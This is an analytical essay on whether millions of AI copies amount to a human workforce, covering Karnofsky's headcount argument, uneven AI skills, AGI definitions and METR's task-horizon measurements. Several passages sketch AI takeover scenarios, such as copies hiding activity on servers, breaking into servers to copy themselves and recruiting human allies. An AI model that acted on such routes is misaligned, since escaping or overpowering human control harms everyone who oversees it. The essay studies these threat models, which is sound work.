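# How many workers is a million AI copies worth? Uneven skills, unreliability and the headcount argument

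## The argument from numbers and the objection to it

The headcount argument is one of several arguments that artificial intelligence could overpower humanity. Many of the others depend on AI being far cleverer than any person, but this one depends only on AI having roughly human ability and on software being cheap to copy. A developer with one such system can run millions of copies, which might outnumber or outwork the people who oppose them. The usual objection is that a running copy of an AI model is not yet equivalent to a human worker, so the number of copies may greatly overstate what they can do.

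A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A developer can load the same weights on many computers at once. Each running session is called an instance, or copy, and copies of one model differ only in their inputs. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, whereas a simple chatbot gives one answer and stops. People who talk about AI "workers" nearly always mean agents.

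### Karnofsky's argument and its premise

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks whether AI systems would win if they turned on people together, and leaves aside why they might do so.

He supposes that around 2036 somebody trains a single AI system that can do roughly the same intellectual tasks as a person. The system has no body, but it can do any work a person could do remotely at a computer. Other writers call such a system a drop-in remote worker, because it could take over any computer-based job without anybody redesigning the job.

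Next comes a point about cost. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Karnofsky adapts his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecast of the computing power that human-level AI would need: about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the system, and about 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives the running time that the same computing power could supply:

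10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough for 300 million copies working for a year each, or "several hundred million" in Karnofsky's wording. He puts this at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The number would then grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could also research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. He concludes that the world would have a civilization-level problem if something with human-like skills and a population in the range of humanity's set out to disempower people. He does not think people could count on switching off the servers, because the copies might recruit human allies to rent other servers, or hide their activity on the ones they already used.

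Hardly any of the readers who commented on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the forum LessWrong asked whether an AI copy was worth a human worker. They mostly asked whether AI systems with different owners could trust one another enough to coordinate, whether the systems could keep power plants going without capable robots, and whether the gap between training and running costs would keep widening.

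Yet the conclusion rests on that equation. Write N for the number of copies and q for the work that one copy gets done, as a multiple of what one competent person gets done in the same time. The number of workers is then

W = N × q

Writers disagree about how to define q, but Karnofsky's premise about remote work amounts to setting it at 1 or higher, which allows him to compare 300 million copies with the staff of Google. He comes close to saying this in a footnote, where he writes that a developer might run fewer, larger copies or more, smaller ones, but that their total productivity should be at least that of several hundred million human-like copies. The argument depends on W, which Karnofsky gets from N by assuming that q is at least 1. Without that assumption, N is only a count of running programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, plays Go at a superhuman level but can do nothing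 else, so 300 million copies of it could not do the work of accountants, engineers or spies.

The argument is still valid, because Karnofsky claims only what would follow if a system able to do any remote job existed, and an objector can accept all of that. The dispute is over whether the systems that developers can run in the millions meet that condition, and such numbers are no longer hypothetical. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI cautions in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that the estimate counts only work on tasks AI could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million employees.

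Later versions of the argument use new figures but keep much the same premise. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats a definition of "powerful AI" that he first published in 2024. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use every interface available to a person working virtually, and carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, as a smart employee would. Its developer can run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate. The comparison with an employee is only one part of this definition, and a real system might meet the parts about intelligence and numbers well before it could work alone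 for weeks.

Speed also complicates the count. In the *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of fast AI progress, a leading company can run about a million copies of superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. One could count these as 50 million thinkers, but only for work limited by thinking speed. Amodei acknowledges that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow his AI geniuses down.

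### Four claims in one objection

People who say that a copy is not a worker may mean any of four things. Each could be true without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest.

One claim is that AI skills are uneven, or jagged. The word comes from a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who used "jagged technological frontier" to describe how AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as hard. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was using "jagged intelligence" by 2024, according to O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026). The 2023 paper described an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some working with GPT-4 and some without. Harvard D3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster on a product-innovation exercise, and graders rated their work about 32% higher in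 quality. On a brand-strategy case, where the decisive clue was in interview notes, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to prompting.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so those numbers are out of date, but the pattern has persisted in newer models. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the paper, wrote in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) that AI could be superhuman at differential medical diagnosis and still bad at running a vending machine.

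Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proposed a way to measure this unevenness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). They take a model's score on each task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. A model that beat people by the same margin on every task would count as perfectly smooth, and so would one that always trailed them by the same margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts in competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. The q in the headcount argument therefore has no single value, and the same copy may be worth ten people in one job and none in another.

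AI models can also struggle with coherence, the ability to keep hold of a purpose over a long stretch of work. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had an AI model run a small shop. The model sometimes made up the address where customers should send payment. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost, and it told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. Looking up a price is not hard for a language model, but this one had trouble because it had to run a business, in which yesterday's purchases constrain today's prices.

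Errors compound as a matter of arithmetic, even for an agent that never loses track of its purpose. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, it will get through a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

The remaining claim is that instances do not learn on the job. An employee who is slow in the first week is usually much better after six months, because they have learned how the firm works and whom to ask. A model's weights normally do not change after training, so a fresh copy starts its hundredth day on a job with only the knowledge it had on the first, plus whatever notes somebody has kept for it.

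Evidence from 2026 gives the objection some support, though it is quickly going out of date. MIT FutureTech's April announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), cited findings that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, which bears directly on Karnofsky's premise about remote work. It also mentioned evidence from the evaluator METR that models can go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. In July, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reported that AI had passed the documented level of human experts on a broad range of bounded, well-specified tasks, but that humans still had advantages, including reliability over long tasks and efficiency of learning.

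### Buying quality with quantity

Defenders of the headcount argument can reply without assuming that any single copy gets better. Someone with a million copies can spend many of them, or much more running time, on one task instead of giving each copy its own job. The methods include longer reasoning, repeated attempts, votes and checks. Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, calls the general practice of using more computing power to improve performance while a model is in use test-time scaling. He thinks its adoption has probably sped up AI progress in general.

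In a September 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

But quality bought in this way uses up headcount. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on LessWrong about how many human-level systems the world will first be able to run, contains a simple way to express the cost. A token is the piece of a word in which language models read and write. If a model needs 1,000 tokens for every one that a person would "use" on the same task, its "capabilities per token" are 0.001. Writing k for this factor,

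number of workers = available computing power × k ÷ computing power per copy

(The post puts k in the denominator, which would make a weaker model count as more workers; its worked example requires the form given here.) With k at 0.001, Karnofsky's 300 million copies do the work of 300,000 people. If costs fell 13-fold each year, developers would make up the thousandfold loss in less than three years. That is a strong point for the defenders, but it assumes that the trend continues and applies to the work in question. Emberson and Roodman measured the trend on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which are very different from work such as running a shop.

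*Counting AGIs* gives a range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of "human-professional equivalents", with most of its methods pointing to the higher end. Its weakness is that it treats k as an average over all kinds of work, so a system counts as generally human-level if the average is about 1. A system that is ten times as productive as a person on half the tasks in a job and useless on the other half averages five, but it cannot finish the job. In the discussion below the post, its writers agreed that the comparison with a drop-in worker is imperfect, since people would use such systems for whatever they do best.

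One commenter on the post argued that the first system to match a human expert may itself be a swarm of millions of copies, in which case the millions add up to one worker. Another replied that such a wasteful system would find ways to become more efficient within hours or days. A third doubted this, because the field already has brilliant human researchers and their work does not produce such sudden gains. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy whom the post quotes, held a milder version of the first commenter's view. He thought an AI workforce able to do every task might at first be smaller than the human one, because matching each human worker would take so much computing power.

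For some work, k is zero. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that people could do many tasks that AI systems could not do with any amount of computing power. More copies don't help with such tasks, so the strength of the reply depends heavily on how many of them are left and whether important jobs depend on them.

### Whether a takeover needs the numbers

Another early critic, who tried in 2022 to turn Karnofsky's post into a concrete scenario, doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of copies to good use before the first developer lost its lead, which might last only 6 to 24 months. The critic gave the example of a manager at a commodity trading firm who suddenly had a million new staff. Somebody would have to write their job descriptions, build a hierarchy and stop them from getting in each other's way. Research might divide up more easily, but new products would still have to go through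 manufacturing, trials and regulators.

The same critic still found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and did not think it depended on such numbers. Rivalry between the United States and China could lead a government to build fortified, secret sites for its AI, which would give the systems the safe base that a takeover would need. Karnofsky also describes a small-scale route, in which a single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself and recruits a few human allies. This route still involves large numbers, since it ends with those allies running a huge population of AIs. A low value of q would therefore weaken the headcount argument without settling whether a takeover is possible, because a small group that is very good at the few skills a takeover requires might not need to match humanity's workforce.

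### From copies to workers

For a given number of copies, everything turns on q. Estimating it takes several steps:

1. Decide what counts as one human-equivalent worker.
2. Measure how long a task an agent can finish.
3. Work out how errors build up when the job is longer than that.
4. Check the results against what agents achieve in real workplaces.
5. Add what repeated attempts, votes and checks can recover.
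6. Subtract for the mistakes that copies share, which more copies will not catch.
7. Divide the work so that weak skills matter less.
8. Find the step that still limits output.
9. Allow for the lack of learning on the job.
10. Judge whether the skill profile is evening out, since a value of q for 2026 may not hold in 2028.
11. Combine these for a million copies, once at ordinary work and once in an attempted takeover, where the mix of skills and the price of a mistake are different.

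## Deciding what counts as one human-equivalent worker

Estimating q, the work one copy gets done as a multiple of one person's, requires reducing a profile of skills to a single number. People who agree on every measurement of an AI system can therefore disagree about how many workers it is worth. Most published definitions reduce the profile in one of three ways. Some average the skills. Others use the weakest one, on the grounds that a worker who lacks an essential skill cannot do the job. Comparative-advantage definitions count only the work people would use the system for, on the assumption that somebody else does the rest.

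### One skill profile, four answers

Suppose that a job calls for four skills in equal measure, and that an AI system works at 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2 times the speed of a competent person. The generalized mean, a standard formula, covers both the averages and the weakest-link rule. For n skills with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how far a strong skill can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, so a gain in one skill fully offsets an equal loss in another. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores, and as p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The last column below applies each result to the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's example.

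| Rule | p | Value of one copy | 300 million copies count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 1.18 | about 350 million workers |
| Geometric mean | 0 (as a limit) | 0.88 | about 260 million |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.56 | about 170 million |
| Minimum | −∞ (as a limit) | 0.2 | 60 million |

These rules suit different ways of arranging the work. The arithmetic mean is right if a copy spends equal time on the four kinds of task and customers will take whatever mix comes out. The harmonic mean applies if every job needs the same amount of each skill. A job that takes a person four hours, one for each skill, takes the system 0.5 + 0.67 + 1 + 5 = 7.17 hours. It therefore works at 4 ÷ 7.17 = 0.56 times the human rate, and spends about 70% of its time on the task it does worst. The minimum describes an assembly line with one copy at each station, where the slowest station sets the pace.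 (The geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is a compromise: doubling any one skill raises it by the same proportion.)

A manager with spare copies could assign more of them to the slow station, which would raise output per copy to the harmonic mean. This works only if the system is slow at the fourth skill rather than unable to do it. If the 0.2 becomes zero, the arithmetic mean falls only from 1.18 to 1.13, but the other three values fall to zero.

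### Averages and the missing memory

The best-known attempt at a single score is an average of ten abilities. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition psychologists built from a century of ability tests, and give each one 10% of the total. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

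GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 points out of 10 for reasoning. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the totals don't show how current models would score.

Because each ability is capped at 10 points, a system far above human level in mathematics gets no extra credit. In the four-skill example, a cap at human level would change the scores to 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, and the average would drop from 1.18 to 0.80. This kind of score can measure how close a system is to one worker, but it can never exceed one.

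An average like this does guard against cherry-picking. Psychologists had settled the structure of the ten abilities before anyone tested an AI system on them, so a developer cannot pass by choosing the abilities its model is good at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, credits the average with this merit. The score is also useful for tracking change, because progress in any ability below its ceiling raises the total.

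A high total score can hide a missing skill. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, severely limiting what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine whose worst parts hold back its power, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total. Users can work around such a gap without closing it, for example by loading a project's entire history into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient, and inadequate for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

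In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on one ability and zero on another gets nine points from the pair, whether it has speed but no memory storage or knowledge but no speed. Reynolds argues that these failures are not comparable, because general intelligence requires memory storage but not speed.

The score depends heavily on the exponent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied the generalized mean to the same profiles, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. The model's score fell to 16% with the geometric mean and to zero with the harmonic mean. The 16% needs some caution, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, and the paper gets a higher figure only by replacing zeros with one-millionth. With ten abilities, a replacement value a thousand times higher would have doubled the result.

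Fourati prefers to average M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He rejects the minimum because it changes only when the worst ability improves. He also simulates a future model whose memory storage has risen from zero to 30%. The increase adds only 3 points to the ordinary mean, but it would raise the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Someone using the ordinary mean would therefore barely notice an improvement that might matter more to an employer than any other.

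Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score measures human-level AI and does not directly predict automation, which is a more basic problem for using it to count workers. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes, the score also leaves out autonomous agency, the capacity to pursue a job without step-by-step prompting, and that is a large part of what an employer pays for.

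### The weakest link and the drop-in worker

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a Google DeepMind framework that scores a system separately on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, without combining the scores into a total. Each score is the percentage of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education. They expect a system above the median in all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings, and one below the median in even a single faculty to struggle in some. This is close to a weakest-link rule, though they offer it as a way to interpret a system's profile, not as a pass mark.

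Most people would fail such a test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair and normally distributed scores, it would be about one in eleven. Employers manage well with everyone else because they hire people for particular jobs and colleagues make up for one another's weaknesses.

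*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) builds this into an economic model. In its main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The model averages a firm's members' scores in each skill, then rates the firm by the harmonic mean of those averages. Either person alone rates 1.8, but the pair averages 5 in both skills and so rates 5. An AI system that scored 3 in both would beat either person alone but lose to the pair. Adding copies of it would not raise its rating, because they would all have the same skills and the averages would stay the same.

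The same model includes coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks and would earn 0.70 working alone. In a firm they earn 2.41, because the others get more done with a coordinator. A test of individuals working alone would rank them last. These results follow from the model's assumptions, including that only one type of AI exists. A developer could run several AI models with different strengths and gain some of the advantage humans have.

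Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, grants that people's skills are uneven relative to one another, but worries that AI may be uneven in an alien way that existing institutions cannot handle. Firms have built job descriptions, qualifications and supervision around the gaps people usually have. They have had much less practice with a colleague who excels at mathematics but makes up the address for customer payments, as the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's experiment did.

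Karnofsky's argument relies on the drop-in remote worker, the strictest standard in common use. To meet it, a system needs every skill that any remote job requires, at the level of a competent employee. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* counts work as remote if a person can do it entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. METR's *AGI* gives a looser definition as the common one, human-level ability across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". That would not be enough, because the remaining tasks might include one that a job depends on.

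If a system met the drop-in standard, one could count its copies as workers without adjustment, at least for remote jobs. But a very uneven system would meet the standard late. Coey points out that by the time its worst skill matches people's, its average and best skills will be far beyond theirs. In the four-skill example, the system would qualify once its fourth skill reached 1.0, when its harmonic mean would already be 1.26. Anyone who had counted its copies as zero workers until then would see the count jump to more than one worker per copy. Coey concludes that judging by worst-case performance is closer to incautious here, although people often defend it as the cautious choice.

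A system might also fail as a drop-in worker for reasons that have little to do with its abilities. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the essayist Gwern suggests asking whether one could hand a task to a human who worked for free, by email, with no memory of earlier dealings. Often one could not. When he wrote a short essay on why cats bite people who are petting them, feedback from GPT-4o and its contemporaries contributed less than 5% of the essay's value. Yet he thought these models could probably have written it if he had reorganized his entire way of working around them. In his phrase, organizations have plenty of human-shaped holes and few AI-shaped ones, because until recently only humans could fill them. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks the ability to do the work.

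### Counting only the work the system is used for

Managers do not normally give a system the task it is worst at if somebody else can do it. In Coey's toy model of this, output is the product of performance on every task (the O-ring form, where one bad step ruins the whole). A person whose skills are all set at 1 produces 1 alone. The AI system in the four-skill example produces 2 × 1.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.6 alone, so by this measure it is worth 0.6 of a person. If each task goes to whichever of them is better at it, together they produce 2 × 1.5 × 1 × 1 = 3, triple what the person produces alone.

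Studies of automation often count in a similar way. Under the scoring instructions in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), AI completes a subtask if the result would satisfy a supervisor or client without a person redoing or substantially revising it. A brief check is allowed. A task's score is the share of its subtasks that AI can complete, weighted by the time they take. The system in the example would score 75%.

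A system that can do three-quarters of a job can't be counted as three-quarters of a worker, because a person still has to do the rest. In the earlier example of a four-hour job, suppose a person does the fourth task and the AI does the other three in 2.17 hours. One person with about 2.2 copies can then finish a job every hour, four times the rate of a person alone, so each copy adds the output of 1.38 workers. But any further copies would be idle, and keeping 300 million copies busy would take about 140 million people.

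Counts based on comparative advantage also depend on someone being able to cheaply send each task to the right worker, human or AI. Coey concedes that some jobs are too messy for this, and that employers may have to give the AI whole bundles of tasks that draw on both its best and worst skills.

Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, drop the assumption. In their model of a knowledge economy, nobody knows in advance who can solve a problem, and asking for help takes time. Each problem has a level of difficulty in two dimensions of knowledge, and a person or machine must know enough in both to solve it. AI is ahead of people in one dimension and behind in the other. Firms may have machines attempt problems first and pass the failures to people, or the other way round.

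Which problems a team of people and machines can solve depends on how they communicate. If they can exchange only complete solutions, which Ide and Talamàs call additive communication, the team can solve only the problems that one of its members could have solved alone. If they can combine partial solutions, which is called superadditive communication, the team can also solve problems that need the machine's knowledge in one dimension and the person's in the other.

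For example, suppose difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the share of problems a person or machine solves alone is the product of its two knowledge levels. A person with levels of 0.5 and 0.6 solves 30% of problems, and a machine with levels of 0.9 and 0.2 solves 18%. Together they solve 38% under additive communication and 54% under superadditive communication.

Suppose also that helping with a problem takes half as long as attempting one. Under superadditive communication, labor income in the model, which equals the output one more person would add, is then 0.88, compared with 0.30 for a person working alone. Raising the machine's strong dimension from 0.9 to 1.0 increases labor income to 1.0. Raising its weak dimension from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts labor income to 0.56, because machines no longer need help with many of the problems that people could help to solve. Under additive communication,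 improving the weak dimension can raise or lower labor income, and raises it when AI's lead in the strong dimension is large enough.

Ide and Talamàs study wages, but their model also has a consequence for q. They assume that machines are abundant, so every person who can usefully supervise machines already has enough of them and an extra machine has to work alone. In the example, the extra machine adds 0.18 to output, which is 0.6 of what a person working alone adds but only a fifth of what a person who supervises machines adds. Raising the machine's weak skill by 0.1 would add 0.09 to its solo output, while raising its strong skill by the same amount would add 0.02. The value of extra copies therefore depends mainly on the weak skill, even in an economy where people gain most from the strong one.

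### The definition that the headcount argument needs

The headcount argument is about AI copies that act against people, so the copies could not rely on people to do the tasks that AI does badly. That rules out the comparative-advantage count, although it is probably the best of the three for forecasting economic output. Karnofsky allows for human allies, but a few allies could handle only rare tasks, such as signing a lease, and not a quarter of all the work of 300 million copies. Averaging across skills is also unsuitable, because extra skill at mathematics cannot make up for an inability to stick to a plan for weeks.

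The argument therefore needs a weakest-link standard, and Karnofsky's premise about remote work supplies one. The premise is stricter than necessary, because AI systems attempting a takeover would not have to be able to do every remote job or fit into vacancies designed for people. Coey expects new sequences of tasks to be built in which AI is strong at every step, and AI systems organizing their own work could presumably build them too.

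A better standard is how much copies can get done without human help on a particular project, counting all the skills it requires and ignoring the rest. If copies are slow at a required skill, the harmonic mean is the right summary, because more of them can work on that part. If they can't do it at all, q is zero for that project, however many copies there are. In the four-skill example, 300 million copies amount to about 170 million workers if the project needs all four skills, and about 415 million if it doesn't need the fourth.

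## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

The four-skill example assumed that we know how fast a copy works at each skill. For real agents, the best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, which expresses an agent's ability as a length of time, or horizon. An eight-hour horizon means something narrower than the ability to do an employee's day of work, although people easily read it that way.

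### How METR gets from a stopwatch to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

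The researchers then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded, or a researcher's estimate if there were no usable timings. AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. METR uses a logistic curve on the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

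p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 0.8, is h ÷ 4^(1/β).

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as a LessWrong user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted from METR's report. Those two points imply a β of about 0.81, and the curve then predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at 66% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. The gap is typical: in the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 paper, explains it by a constant chance of failure in each minute of a task.)

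For counting workers, the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% one. A manager who hands out a hundred tasks at the 50% horizon gets fifty good results and has to find out which ones they are. Most employers would not keep a person who failed that often, and many would not accept one failure in five either. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extrapolating GPT-5's curve to 99% gives about half a minute. This is not a measurement, but it suggests that a two-hour horizon may be of little use to an employer who needs near-certainty.

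A horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent spends on it. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error.

### A trend that outgrew its tasks

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate. If the trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

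Progress has since been faster. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates using a larger set of 228 tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose "biological anchors" report supplied Karnofsky's figures, forecast that month that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. When she made the forecast, the record was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

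She did not take the 12 hours literally, though. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long people would take on them. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks to estimate where the chart would have stood on September 1, 2026, and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He disputes this figure because it is more than 100 times the horizons he derives from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work.

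### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks on November 20 with a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and the article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, close to the 3.6 months above.

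Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, a job its own researchers do, and those researchers judged none of the results useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer at once. It is harder to apply if success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

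Models are nevertheless improving at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a standard METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is compatible with the finding that no evaluation was useful if METR's bar marks roughly competent work, since a competent evaluation can still be one that nobody needs. Usefulness is the stricter test, and the relevant one for counting workers. If an organization can use none of the evaluations its copies design, q for that job is zero, however close the best attempt came. But given the past year's improvement, q may not stay at zero for long. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

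### Testing the measure

METR fits its curve on the assumption that doubling the time a task takes people always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without this assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which models had solved it, then compared that with the time it took people. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

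Their version predicted held-out results better than the standard curve on all 12 measures they used. It changes the estimates most for models of the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and hardly at all for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks might include another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, and nobody can tell in advance. Raising the horizon from one week to one month could be trivial or very hard.

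METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even if it comes from a few people or a guess. As a second check, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of November 29. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that alone would change the 12-hour estimate to anything from 5 to 28 hours.

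The data are also thin in places. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, pointed out that the year's progress at the frontier was between horizons of one and four hours, a range with just 14 tasks. A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, answered a related worry about the logistic curve by saying that many other curves fit the data reasonably well and produce the same exponential trend.

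The harshest critic is Nathan Witkin, who thinks in *Against the METR graph* that the whole chart should be discarded. He objects first to the tasks. Their instructions are clear, a single mistake seldom does much harm, and the environment doesn't change on its own while the agent works. METR had itself scored the tasks for "messiness", meaning how many of 16 features of difficult real-world work each one had. None of the models in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the tasks in the main set had published solutions, which models might have memorized.

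He also criticizes the human timings. METR recruited most of the people it timed through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task. They were often unfamiliar with the work, and each task had about three successful timings. When METR compared such contractors with its own engineers on problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knew the code.

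METR had not commented when the magazine Transformer published Witkin's essay, but it has addressed much of the criticism elsewhere. It agrees that its timings probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer with little context two hours. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but were improving at a similar rate on both. They argue that even if every horizon were ten times too long, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that can do days or weeks of software work.

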